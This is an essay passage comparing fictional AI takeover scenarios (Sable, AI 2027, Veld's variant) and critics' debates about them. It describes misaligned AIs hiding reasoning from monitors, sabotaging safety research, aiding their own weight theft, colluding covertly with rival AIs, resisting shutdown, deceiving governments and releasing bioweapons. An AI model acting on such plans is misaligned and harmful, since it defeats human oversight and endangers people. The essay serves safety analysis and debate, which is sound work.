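*Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, on the book's website, says the story makes Galvanic cautious so that readers would not put the disaster down to cynicism about AI companies. It says the most reckless real companies will probably be markedly worse, and that they are the ones that count, because a superintelligence will still exist if three responsible companies decline to build one and a fourth goes ahead. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* concedes that the carelessness of Galvanic and of humanity is "one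 of the weakest points in the story." A sufficiently paranoid company would have shut Sable down at the first warning signs and, after a few more attempts, backed away altogether. That company would not have killed everyone "with its own hands," but somebody else might still have done so.

This argument for caution is sound as far as it goes. It doesn't require the other companies to be close, only that one of them gets there eventually. But the value of caution depends on how far behind they are. If the next company is a month behind, Galvanic's restraint gains a month. A three-year lead allows three years of research into making AI safe, or of negotiation over the treaty to stop development that Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to.

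Competition also shaped how Sable reasons. Galvanic's safety staff would have found it easier to supervise a model that reasoned in English. But reasoning in vectors makes a model more capable, and according to the book, no AI company can turn down such a discovery without falling behind. So competitors help explain why nobody can read Sable's thoughts, why restraint at Galvanic would not have saved the world, and why Sable wants a plague. Competitors put pressure on Galvanic from the start and on Sable after a few months, but they never restrain either.

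The story uses the rival companies in two ways that do not fit together very well. If Galvanic is careful, another company is ready to rush ahead. That company should be just as ready in the main plot, where Galvanic is careless, and its model should be nearly as dangerous as Sable. Yet it produces nothing that Sable has to deal with. The sabotage may explain this if the company is more than five months behind. If it is closer than that, the story should include a second system like Sable.

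### The dispute over the jump

Sable has few equals in the story, and critics have argued at length over the related question of how different it is from earlier models. In the first version of the review, Collier wrote that the book depends on an intelligence explosion but neither explains nor defends the idea.

Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), whose title uses the book's initials. He pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about an AI that cannot improve itself much until well after humanity has lost control because they wanted to show that the danger does not depend on an intelligence explosion. He also denied that a fast rise has to end with a single AI. He thinks Yudkowsky expects by default a rise so rapid that the first system might seize everything, but he sees no reason why several systems could not rise roughly in parallel. His 2016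 novel *Crystal Society* uses that premise.

Harms quotes a passage from the book that makes the same point. It says the story could have been about "thousands of superhuman machine intelligences around the world," all waiting for the day when a change of strategy would succeed militarily. The online supplement describes the emergence of a single dominant AI as "a hard call."

Clara Collier replied in the comments on Harms's essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum. She agreed that her wording had been too extreme but maintained that the scenario makes sense only if there is a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems. She wrote that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a completely new ability and desire to escape, and that within months it can take over the world. She asked why, if Sable were only a stronger version of existing models, nothing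 people had learned from controlling those models would help to contain it.

Other participants disputed her reading of the plot, and the passages they quote settle some of the points:

- Sable's desire to escape is not new. The authors write that people had caught models thinking about how to avoid retraining as far back as 2024. Galvanic had also trained its models not to escape, and had tested its safeguards on earlier ones.
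- Sable does not invent reasoning in vectors. Engineers built that in, as Collier accepted when she reread the chapter. But Sable does develop a new way of thinking within that medium, in about an hour, and this is what defeats the monitoring tools.
- Sable's success in steering its own training does seem to be new. The participant who objected most strongly to Collier's summary said that he would probably have let the point stand if she had put it that way.

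Harms is right that there is no intelligence explosion before people lose, and Collier's narrower claim about the story is also correct. Three engineering advances arrive in one model, the model runs at a scale nobody has tried with this method, and by morning it can outwit its makers. A defender in the LessWrong discussion replied that large training runs often combine several advances, and gave the step from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to its reasoning model o1 as a comparison. But even he placed the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile of strangeness, given current trends.

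It is harder to say whether the authors' wider argument needs the jump. One participant suggested two ways to do without it. Training might scramble a model's reasoning enough that monitors couldn't follow it, without making the model any smarter. Or a company might relax its safeguards for a test, and a model that knew it was being watched might behave well enough to keep them relaxed. Either would be enough for an escape, but the escaped AI would be about as capable as the one in use the week before, and probably about as capable as other companies' best models. That would remove most of Sable's superiority.

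Collier is also unconvinced that greater intelligence is enough to take over the world. She expects a wide range of ability levels at which an AI surpasses human experts but cannot overthrow humanity by itself, and thinks the outcome in that range depends a lot on what people do, including people with their own AI systems. The biologists she has asked doubt that anyone could do the kind of bioengineering in these stories without many slow rounds of real experiments. If they are right, Sable's virus takes longer to make, and the military laboratories have more time to finish a model that Sable cannot reach.

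Other readers have noticed the jump too. The forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects similar complaints ("FOOM" is slang for an intelligence explosion). The philosopher William MacAskill objects that the book skips the period between present models and strong superintelligence, when people could use large amounts of AI labor to make the next generation safe. The computer scientist Boaz Barak says the book contains an unstated assumption that a sharp threshold separates superintelligent AI from other AI.

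According to one reply to the post, the sudden break would come in testing, even if AI itself improves smoothly. If models behave as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, nobody could find out whether the safety training works until one of the models could take over. That follows only if models do hide their intentions, which the post's author calls an assumption.

A smooth path also changes the number of AIs. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares list other ways the story could have begun. In one of them there is never a breakthrough. AI spreads gradually through the economy, people patch its faults as they appear, and then on an ordinary Tuesday the world passes the point at which "coordinated AIs" could cut humanity out if they tried. That version needs no overnight jump, but the AIs in it are plural and have to cooperate, which the authors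 expect advanced AIs to do. The story with thousands of waiting machines is the same in this respect. The jump may not be necessary for their conclusion that everyone dies, but it does a great deal to explain why Sable is alone. (One participant in the LessWrong discussion goes further and doubts that there will be one decisive system at all.)

### The video version

AI in Context, the video channel of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, retold the scenario in a 40-minute video that also had to explain the book's main arguments. Its makers simplified the plot to save time and to bring Sable closer to existing AI, and they list eight key changes. The video's Sable reasons in ordinary text, lacks the parallel scaling law and human-like memory, and runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind. It adjusts its own weights directly, while the book's Sable plants thoughts for Galvanic's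 training to reinforce. The list also includes changes involving the book's Sable-mini and obedient biomedical specialist.

The makers say they did this to show that a dangerous situation could arise from more capable versions of present technology, without a major breakthrough, and not to criticize the book's realism. The video's companion page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, cites o1's results on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, to support the idea that one run can bring a large advance.

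None of the eight changes concerns other AI companies or their models, but some of them leave less reason to think that only one company's system could escape. In the book, Galvanic has a training method that nobody has used before, and a competitor without it could not easily repeat the overnight run. In the retelling, Sable is made from familiar parts, which makes the escape more plausible but also makes a similar system easier for another company to build.

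Collier asked why all the instances of Sable should stay perfectly aligned with each other throughout the takeover. The book partly answers this, since the machines share memories during the night of the run and later copies inherit the thoughts that Sable planted. Copies that think separately have less to keep them aligned. After its escape, the book's Sable refuses to train itself into something smarter because it expects the training to change its goals. A version of Sable that adjusts its own weights takes that risk, and if two of its copies came to want different things, they would be rivals.

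## AI 2027: a leading system that makes a deal with its Chinese rival

U3 and Sable deceive, sabotage or replace other AI systems, but they never bargain with them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, and the two strongest systems make a deal in both.

AI 2027 comes from the AI Futures Project. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander turned the group's material into a narrative. The scenario is closer to a forecast than the other stories because the group aimed for predictive accuracy, although they call much of the result guesswork. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and say they had no particular ending in mind. They first wrote the ending in which humanity loses, then a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same situation.

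When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though a note in the web version adds that their median estimates were somewhat later. They have kept revising their forecasts. In July 2025, for example, they moved their median date for a superhuman coder (an AI that does the best engineers' programming faster and more cheaply) a year and a half later, but still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

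### Where the competitors stand in 2027

AI 2027 invents an American front-runner, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real company. In late 2025, the other companies are three to nine months behind it. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is about six months behind in mid-2026. China has only about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, so its government gradually merges the country's AI research into one project led by DeepCent. It also sends most new chips to a guarded zone at a nuclear power plant.

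DeepCent then catches up when Chinese intelligence steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, in February 2027. "AI 2027" suggests that the thieves use an insider's credentials to take about 4% of the file from each of some 25 servers in under two hours. Unlike U3, Agent-2 does not arrange its own theft. The scenario treats Agent-2 as mostly aligned, and DeepCent trains it further and uses it to speed up its own research, so the theft gives OpenBrain a real competitor.

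The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks. By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. It is unlikely to catch up, since AI makes its research 10 times faster and OpenBrain's 25 times faster.

The other American companies are further back, about six months behind OpenBrain. In July 2027 they release systems that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. They press for rules that would slow OpenBrain down, but the President is already on its side. OpenBrain responds by releasing a cheap public model, Agent-3-mini, that is far better than anything these competitors sell. The competitors do nothing else before the story divides.

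In August 2027, the American companies trailing OpenBrain together own half of the world's AI computing power, though no single one of them controls it all. OpenBrain has 20% and DeepCent has 10%. The White House draws up a plan to hand the trailing companies' data centers to OpenBrain if China threatens the American lead. It would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

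Intelligence officials in AI 2027 worry that an AI might escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary. This is close to what happens, but the AI allies itself with the adversary's AI.

### One committee vote

In September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which think about 50 times faster than people. Training has made Agent-4 want to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats everything else, including honesty, as an annoying constraint. It expects OpenBrain to let it design the next model, Agent-5, so it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself rather than try to escape.

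Agent-3, the older model that checks Agent-4's work, finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, and other tests detect Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower goes to the press, a joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

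The two endings split at the committee's vote. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down. Agent-4 is equally capable in both, so the outcome depends on how two committee members vote, whereas the lone-agent picture requires the AI's abilities alone to settle it. AI 2027 adds that Agent-4 could very plausibly have hidden its scheming, in which case the committee would have had nothing to vote on.

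### Two misaligned systems find each other

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 carries on more cautiously. By November 2027 it understands its own workings well enough to build Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. DeepCent is now three months behind. China's leader fears both American power and misaligned AI, so he offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President it makes no sense to stop while winning, and he agrees.

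By December Agent-5 could plausibly stage an open coup, but people could probably still switch it off. It prefers to make itself indispensable to officials as the best adviser they have ever had. It is in less of a hurry than U3. AI 2027 explains that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, since a few years' delay would put only a tiny part of the space it hopes to settle out of its reach.

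Agent-5's patience gives its competitor time to grow. By early 2028 DeepCent has a mildly superhuman model, DeepCent-2. Only DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place, and it doesn't warn anyone. It is misaligned too, with somewhat different goals, and the two systems collude, agreeing to support each other's interests against humans. AI 2027 does not describe how they make contact, but a footnote to the other ending suggests that an AI could plant euphemisms in public writing that only another AI would understand.

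Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments set up special industrial zones managed by AIs, and by the end of 2028 the factories are producing a million robots a month. Unlike U3, which had to attack while people still had nearly all the soldiers and factories, these two systems get their soldiers and factories from the governments they are deceiving.

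In 2029 the governments make peace and, on the AIs' advice, agree to replace both systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, whose goal is supposedly to help both countries flourish. Its actual goals are a compromise between those of Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, made to avoid a fight between them.

A simple promise between the two AIs would give little protection, because whichever became stronger could break it. Instead, both AIs help design a joint successor and its hardware, which both countries install in stages while monitors watch. The web version of *AI 2027* gives the example of one side defecting when 30% of the replacement is complete. That side would have to fight the 30% of its own machines that now obey the agreement and all of the other side's machines. Either side can keep a secret data center running the old AI, but once most of its chips are new, its own infrastructure will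 hunt for that data center.

The scheme needs AIs that can build a successor with exactly the goals they choose. "AI 2027" says this is impossible today but will be easy once somebody has solved alignment for superintelligent systems, as Agent-4 seems to have done by the time it builds Agent-5. The scheme also needs DeepCent-2 to be able to tell whether Agent-5 has cheated in the design, which is harder to believe. Agent-5 is "wildly superintelligent" by mid-2028. Earlier in the story, Agent-3 cannot understand the internal language of Agent-4, which is only one generation ahead of it. If Agent-5 outclasses DeepCent-2 to the same degree, it could write its own goals into Consensus-1 and present them as a compromise. DeepCent-2 does have until 2029 to improve, but "AI 2027" doesn't discuss the problem.

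On either reading, the world has one independent AI agent from 2029, down from at least two in 2028. Neither rival defeats the other; they form a singleton by agreement, which Bostrom's definition allows. Consensus-1 spends months covering the planet with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way, infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks defenders could do more to stop the biological attack.

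### The slowdown ending: five companies disappear into one

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and the safety team questions isolated copies one by one. The copies still come up with the same simple lie, that their research is too complicated for humans to understand, but they contradict each other on the details. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English but speeds up AI research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. The safety work has slowed OpenBrain enough for DeepCent to catch up.

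The President uses the Defense Production Act in November 2027 to protect the American position. He effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of the top five companies trailing OpenBrain and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders cooperate because they get a place in the merged project. The oversight committee now includes five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and its former competitors, and five to ten government officials.

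The former competitors no longer have AI systems of their own, but they still have some influence. Any change to the written rules for OpenBrain's models needs the full committee's approval, and every member can read the logs of every other member's conversations with the AI. The former competitors can therefore make it harder for any one member to use the AI to seize power, a danger that AI 2027 takes seriously in addition to misaligned AI.

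With five times DeepCent's computing power, OpenBrain slowly pulls ahead again, using models whose reasoning its researchers can check. Its next model, Safer-2, is aligned. By February 2028, Safer-3 speeds up AI research by a factor of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent-1, and American cyberattacks are slowing the Chinese project by 40%. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but cannot slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese government settles for a quick fix, which fails.

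By June both governments are taking advice from superhuman AIs. OpenBrain's Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be loyal. American diplomats tell Chinese leaders this and offer to prove it if they can examine DeepCent-2's weights, but the Chinese leaders suspect a trick. They do run tests Safer-4 designed, and DeepCent-2 passes, possibly by sabotaging them. As with Claudius in Clymer's story, a competitor's AI makes a correct accusation, but the people who need to hear it distrust the AI's owner.

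In July, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4, admits that it does not care about China at all, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. Safer-4 replies that it is aligned with its American owners. Because the American side is stronger, the deal gives Safer-4 the rights to most resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let the United States overthrow the Chinese government in return for another few percent of those resources.

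The AIs hide this bargain behind a public peace treaty, and Consensus-1 enforces both. In this ending, its overriding purpose is to uphold the treaty, regardless of later orders or retraining. Once it runs on most of the chips in both countries, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war. Safer-4 reports the whole negotiation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. Around 2030, the Chinese government tries to suppress pro-democracy protests, but its AI systems sabotage the attempt. The government falls in a bloodless coup, and countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

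The agents in this ending are harder to count. "AI 2027" first says that the new hardware will run only Consensus-1, but a month later the factories are making chips for any AI that complies with the treaty, and in 2029 people are taking advice from a later Safer model. Probably two agents with separate goals survive, one aligned and one misaligned, under an enforcer that neither can overrule. DeepCent-2 keeps its part of space even though this is the hopeful ending.

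### Whether the story erases the other companies

In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion, the critic SE Gyges objects that the scenario erases every competitor except one. Gyges reads it as a variation on OpenAI's business plan and writes "OpenAI" in place of the scenario's "OpenBrain". This reading would explain why only American AI can turn out aligned, and why the government closes the company's competitors and lets it absorb their staff and hardware. Another forum user, S.K., replied that the rivals still exist but have less influence because their models are weaker and their research gets less help from AI.

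One commenter on *AGI probably not 2027*, a LessWrong post about Gyges's essay, thinks Gyges misreads the name OpenBrain, but was still struck by the assumption that one American company will soon be so far ahead that the others matter less than China. In the same comments, an *AI 2027* author said that the scenario depicts a bumbling government captured by lobbyists and chief executives, so the authors are not recommending the merger that Gyges finds convenient for OpenAI.

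Taken literally, Gyges's objection is wrong about DeepCent, which lasts until the final deal and gets more out of the leading system than any rival does in the stories of U3 and Sable. It is a much fairer complaint about the American companies. In the slowdown ending, they lose their projects through a step described in enough detail for readers to examine, with a named law, a sale and seats on a committee. In the race ending, nobody uses that law, and AI 2027 never mentions the companies again, although they own half of the world's AI computing power. When America installs Consensus-1, it replaces the chips that run Agent-5, but AI 2027 does not say what is running on the other chips.

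S.K.'s reply partly explains this. In the slowdown ending, the five companies add 30 percentage points to OpenBrain's share of computing power, an average of about six each. A typical one therefore has less hardware than DeepCent, and it lacks DeepCent's stolen copy of Agent-2.

But the dates in AI 2027 give these companies time to catch up. OpenBrain has Agent-4 in September 2027. If the others stayed three to nine months behind, they would have something similar between December 2027 and June 2028, well before Consensus-1 replaces Agent-5 in 2029. With less hardware they would probably take longer. Even so, DeepCent-2 was only mildly superhuman when it saw through Agent-5, and at least one American system should have been able to do the same. Perhaps Agent-5, which the public could use by mid-2028, was so much better that customers and investors abandoned the other companies, but AI 2027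 doesn't say so.

In AI 2027, a rival seems to get a deal only if it can fight back. DeepCent-2 is weaker than Agent-5, just as the American companies' models are, but it has the Chinese state behind it, with an army, its own factories, and data centers that American hackers struggle to reach. Agent-5 would have to fight a war to get rid of DeepCent-2, whereas it already has great influence over the government that regulates the American companies.

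The AI Futures Project has since dropped its assumption about the size of OpenBrain's lead over the other American companies. In its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two of those companies are one month behind.

### Do the rivals only make things harder?

In his reply to Collier, Max Harms argued that the competing AIs in AI 2027 matter mainly because racing makes things harder. Much of the plot supports him. The argument for keeping Agent-4 is that DeepCent is two months behind, and the President refuses a pause because America is winning. Even in the slowdown ending, some people beg for more time to check Safer-4 but don't get it because DeepCent is too close. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the scenario's authors, likewise describes the competition as an arms race that leads both countries to cut corners on safety.

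In the race ending, the deal makes little difference to people, although it seems to contradict Harms because the leading AI now has to share the future with a rival that acts for itself. Without DeepCent-2, Agent-5 would still have captured the American government and would still have wanted humans out of the way eventually. The deal mostly affects which goals Consensus-1 inherits. In a footnote, AI 2027 passes over the Chinese system's part in the final "utopia" because it "didn't seem important."

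DeepCent-2 could have made a difference by revealing that Agent-5 was misaligned. A system loyal to China would have had every reason to warn Beijing, and China's leader was already frightened enough to listen. DeepCent-2 kept quiet because it was misaligned too and was planning the same thing as Agent-5. AI 2027 attributes this misalignment to the fact that DeepCent was also racing.

Harms's view fits the slowdown ending less well. DeepCent-2 considers the Chinese population an impediment and would presumably have removed them if it had been the only superhuman AI. Because it has to bargain with Safer-4, it leaves Earth alone and accepts a minority share of space. Safer-4 therefore protects people from DeepCent-2, which no AI does for people in the stories of U3 and Sable.

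That protection depends on the aligned system being stronger when the bargaining starts. Safer-4 is stronger because OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power, and OpenBrain has that much only because it absorbed its American competitors. If those companies had stayed independent, OpenBrain's advantage would have been two to one, and it might never have regained the lead it gave up to make its AI safe.

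## A 2026 scenario in which the rivals are one month behind

On January 11, 2026, the AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variation on AI 2027 in which two American companies start only a month behind OpenBrain. Steven Veld wrote it while in ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a research training program. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had both worked on AI 2027, helped him choose the events. Veld says he considers these events the most likely, and the other two broadly agree that they are at least plausible.

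He dropped the single dominant company because several firms seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and he expected that to continue through 2027. Max Harms had already objected in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) to the way AI 2027 lumps the American companies together. In the comments, someone who appears to be one of the scenario's authors conceded that the race was closer than they had realized. The commenter still thought the old assumption was reasonable, because the race is unusually close now and will probably return to one company leading by a couple of months.

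### Two main changes and three smaller ones

In Veld's scenario, OpenBrain's strong American competitors are NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. DeepCent, the Chinese company, is still more than six months behind. The other main change is that Agent-4, OpenBrain's misaligned model, sees its shutdown coming and resists. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, Agent-4 does nothing to prevent OpenBrain from switching it off. In comments printed with Veld's scenario, Kokotajlo admits it was a flaw in AI 2027 that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies."

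Veld also made three smaller changes. Alignment is slightly easier, the American government reacts somewhat more competently, and the AIs' ability to persuade and manipulate people matters more. He kept the year 2027 because changing too many things would make the comparison harder to interpret. He thinks much the same could happen in 2030 or 2035, since the plot depends more on how fast AI improves once it takes off than on when it takes off.

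Five changes are too many to isolate the effect of close competition. To do that, a writer would have to shorten OpenBrain's lead and change nothing else in AI 2027.

### Three American companies become one

The three companies near the front differ on how to build a model. OpenBrain switches to "neuralese," reasoning in a form that people cannot read, and NeuroMorph quickly copies it. Elaris tries the technique, finds that it makes misbehavior harder to catch, and goes back to readable text because its reputation depends on reliability.

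Competition also pushes the companies to sell their best models early to pay for more chips. A hospital network has NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 update the software that dispenses its medication. To make the system faster, Neuro-2 removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four intensive-care patients die. The logs show that it had identified the risk of overdoses and did not tell the engineers. After protests in several states, Congress requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy their most advanced models for testing. It also authorizes $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain.

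Veld's commentary describes three effects of a close race. Companies have less time for safety, which makes a catastrophe more likely. They also release powerful models sooner, which probably makes a catastrophe less likely, because the public and the government see what AI can do. Finally, the models are more varied, which could help or hurt. Veld gave the first effect little weight in the plot because OpenBrain spends only 3% of its computing power on alignment even in AI 2027, so a closer race could not make it much more careless.

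One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, doubted the second effect. He predicted that four hospital deaths would be in the news for a day, and that it would take something like 10,000 deaths to change people's minds. Even then, he thought, people would demand a halt to AI rather than better alignment. Veld agreed that people might not care until it was too late, but replied that the most drastic measures in his story come from the executive branch, which intelligence and defense officials advise directly.

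The accident also leads indirectly to a safer model. NeuroMorph develops probes that detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to train Elara-3, a model that reasons in neuralese without the misbehavior Elaris had seen before. A single secretive company might not have made both the mistake and the discovery.

But by August both competitors are falling further behind, and in September OpenBrain has Agent-4, the first superhuman AI researcher. Veld does not say how many months ahead OpenBrain is by then. His scenario therefore starts with a close race but does not show several companies reaching superhuman AI together.

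The three companies also consolidate. In October NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, whose flagship model is Elara-3, and NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the combined company. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of the leader OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, a follower, because the government has come to trust Elaris's model more. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the government uses the same law to give the followers' computing power to the leader. In both versions, the United States has a single leading project before the end of 2027.

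### Agent-4 finds an ally in China

Agent-4 prepares in case OpenBrain discovers that it is misaligned. It could send its own weights to an outside computer, but it would then have few chips, no allies and no alibi if anyone caught it. Instead, it uses its role in guarding OpenBrain's systems to let the next Chinese attempt to steal its weights succeed. U3 escapes in a similar way, but its copies form one system wherever they run. When Agent-4 arrives at DeepCent, another misaligned AI already manages most of the work there.

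DeepCent made Deep-1 from its stolen copy of Agent-2. DeepCent's staff tell Deep-1 to learn what it can from Agent-4. Deep-1 starts a few copies of Agent-4, bypasses the monitoring and talks to them. The two models agree to something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working throughout DeepCent. Each expects to end up powerless against the United States without the other. Each would do best by cooperating only until it could seize power alone, but the alliance holds because neither can ever do so.

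Another reader asked why Deep-1 would need a partner, and why Agent-4, which is far more intelligent, would not simply take over the merged system. Veld replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that Deep-1 cannot easily understand Agent-4's weights. Copying Agent-4's abilities might also disturb Deep-1's own goals, and Agent-4 could deliberately do poor work if Deep-1 tried to use it without its consent. Agent-4 can demand full cooperation because it has other ways to escape. Deep-1's main protection is DeepCent's staff, who decide which models run on their servers and trust Deep-1 more than an American model.

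That protection looks weak, because Deep-1 has just shown that it can get around the staff's monitoring, and Agent-4 is better at deception. Veld acknowledged that Deep-1 should probably have merged more slowly and that he was unsure how the game theory would play out.

### Two AI systems examine each other

In October a whistleblower leaks an internal memo about Agent-4's misalignment. The President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to evaluate each other. The Department of Energy runs several copies of each model, isolates every copy from the rest, and gives them the memories and output logs of both models. In a week the copies carry out hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. They decode each other's memories, set each other practical tasks while watching for sabotage, and look for internal signs of deception.

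Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident, correctly, that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, including evidence that it helped with its own theft, and it points out anything that looks suspicious in Elara-3's behavior. Human experts find the results ambiguous but consider Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned. They also conclude that a misaligned model of this kind could probably protect its goals from further training, so the developer would have to shut it down and train a new one by different methods.

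The President orders OpenBrain to stop running Agent-4, while Elaris may continue to run Elara-3 under strict controls. In Clymer's story and in AI 2027, officials reject a correct accusation because it comes from a competitor's AI. Elara-3 also belongs to a competitor, but the government organizes the test itself, holds data from both companies and already has evidence from OpenBrain's own researchers. It also has another advanced model to use instead. If Elaris had been six months behind, shutting down Agent-4 would have set the country back much more. This is the clearest benefit of a close competitor in the plot, but the United States still falls behind China for the first time in early November.

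In Beijing, the published results have the opposite effect, because Chinese experts rely on Deep-1 to interpret them and it encourages the experts to doubt them. Many come to believe that Washington rejected Agent-4 because it would not support American ambitions. DeepCent still freezes its copies of Agent-4, since Agent-4 might be a saboteur and Deep-1 is now almost as capable. DeepCent renames the improved model Deep-2. Before the freeze is complete, Agent-4 sends its weights to cryptocurrency-mining farms and regional cloud providers around the world.

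### More than a dozen countries take Agent-4 in

On November 5 Agent-4 publishes its own weights wherever it can. It does not worry about who downloads them, because it can resist retraining and refuse any work that does not suit it. It then writes to political leaders in several dozen countries, telling them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance and that without its help they will soon be client states. These countries have more to gain from accepting Agent-4's help than the United States or China, because they have no comparable AI of their own.

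The United States threatens to expel the diplomats and restrict the trade of any government that runs Agent-4. It also sets aside 15% of the country's AI computing power for governments that let American inspectors check their large data centers, and offers them access to Elara-3. Its closest allies get limited votes on the committee that oversees American AI. Many countries accept the computing power. More than a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse to sign and begin using Agent-4 for minor tasks.

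Agent-4 makes itself necessary to governments. It helps hackers, terrorists and other criminals, and then crime falls sharply under governments that use it for policing. As international tension rises, some countries let it choose targets for drones and cruise missiles. In others, it secretly plants a backdoor in the military's software. It also works with a few terrorist groups to make viruses. Neither Agent-4 nor Deep-2 manages to break into any country's nuclear command system.

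Releasing the weights gives Agent-4 a presence in many states without creating new competitors, much as theft does for U3. Veld at least explains why new owners cannot change the copies' goals, but he does not discuss whether those goals might drift apart on their own.

### A 10% chance of victory and three-quarters of space

By late November, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and much of that depends on getting people to fight each other. Waiting would let them gather more weapons, but the United States has far more computing power and would soon improve Elara-3 well beyond them. They decide to provoke a crisis now and settle for a deal if that fails.

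On December 4 an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data center in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that they might respond with nuclear weapons if the United States keeps advancing its AI. The Americans have just regained the lead and are tempted to ignore the threats. Elara-3 advises against it, because the AIs behind the threats fear retaliation less than human leaders would. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and stops there. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably cannot start a large enough war, and they contact Elara-3.

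They disclose their weapons and offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for most of space. The three systems agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space, Agent-4 will get 25%, and Elara-3 will manage the other 25% for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

The deal gives Agent-4 and Deep-2 a much larger share than their chances of winning a war would justify. For a system that cares only about how much of space it can expect to control, a 10% chance of getting all of it is worth the same as a guaranteed 10%, and the deal gives them 75%. Their estimate also predates the restrained American response, so their real chance by the time they bargain is presumably even lower. They can demand so much because a war would kill a great many people even if they lost, and Elara-3 is the only side that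 cares about those deaths. Like the people it represents, Elara-3 would also rather be sure of a small share than risk losing everything. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the aligned system is also the stronger party, but it keeps most of space.

A reader pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to prove they had the weapons they had been trying to hide. Veld answered on the AI Futures Project's blog that they would strike almost at once if there were no deal, so Elara-3 would have little time to use the information against them. Kokotajlo is less sure that the bargain would happen. He finds the sequence a bit too fast and optimistic, and suggests that the United States might have kept racing and "won everything," or a third world war might have broken out. But he takes the sequence seriously because similar things happen quite often in the tabletop exercises his group runs.

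Because either side might soon become strong enough to break the deal, the three AIs design their own version of Consensus-1 to enforce it, as two AIs do in AI 2027. Making enough chips for it takes nearly a year. Until then, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model. The economy suffers badly, and people put up with stifling surveillance meant to find hidden data centers and biological laboratories.

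The public knows about Consensus-1 and the arms control treaty it enforces. Only the highest levels of the American government know that it will also divide up space. Veld thinks other governments would be suspicious but would sign anyway, because the alternatives are war or subordination to an American superintelligence, and every AI advising them recommends the treaty. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. In later decades, Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government, and people settle their quarter of space under a world government led by the United States.

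### How much the closer race explains

In Veld's scenario, humans survive 2027 and still possess Earth, and three AI systems still have separate goals. Most of the important steps toward this outcome depend on his other changes as well as the shorter lead, and some do not require close American competitors at all.

| Step in the plot | Does it need close American rivals? | Other changes it relies on |
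|---|---|---|
| Elara-3 can examine Agent-4 and report honestly | Yes | Easier alignment |
| The President shuts Agent-4 down | Partly, because another advanced model is available | A more capable government |
| Agent-4 reaches China and joins Deep-1 | No | Agent-4's resistance |
| Other countries adopt Agent-4 | No | Agent-4's resistance and stronger persuasion |
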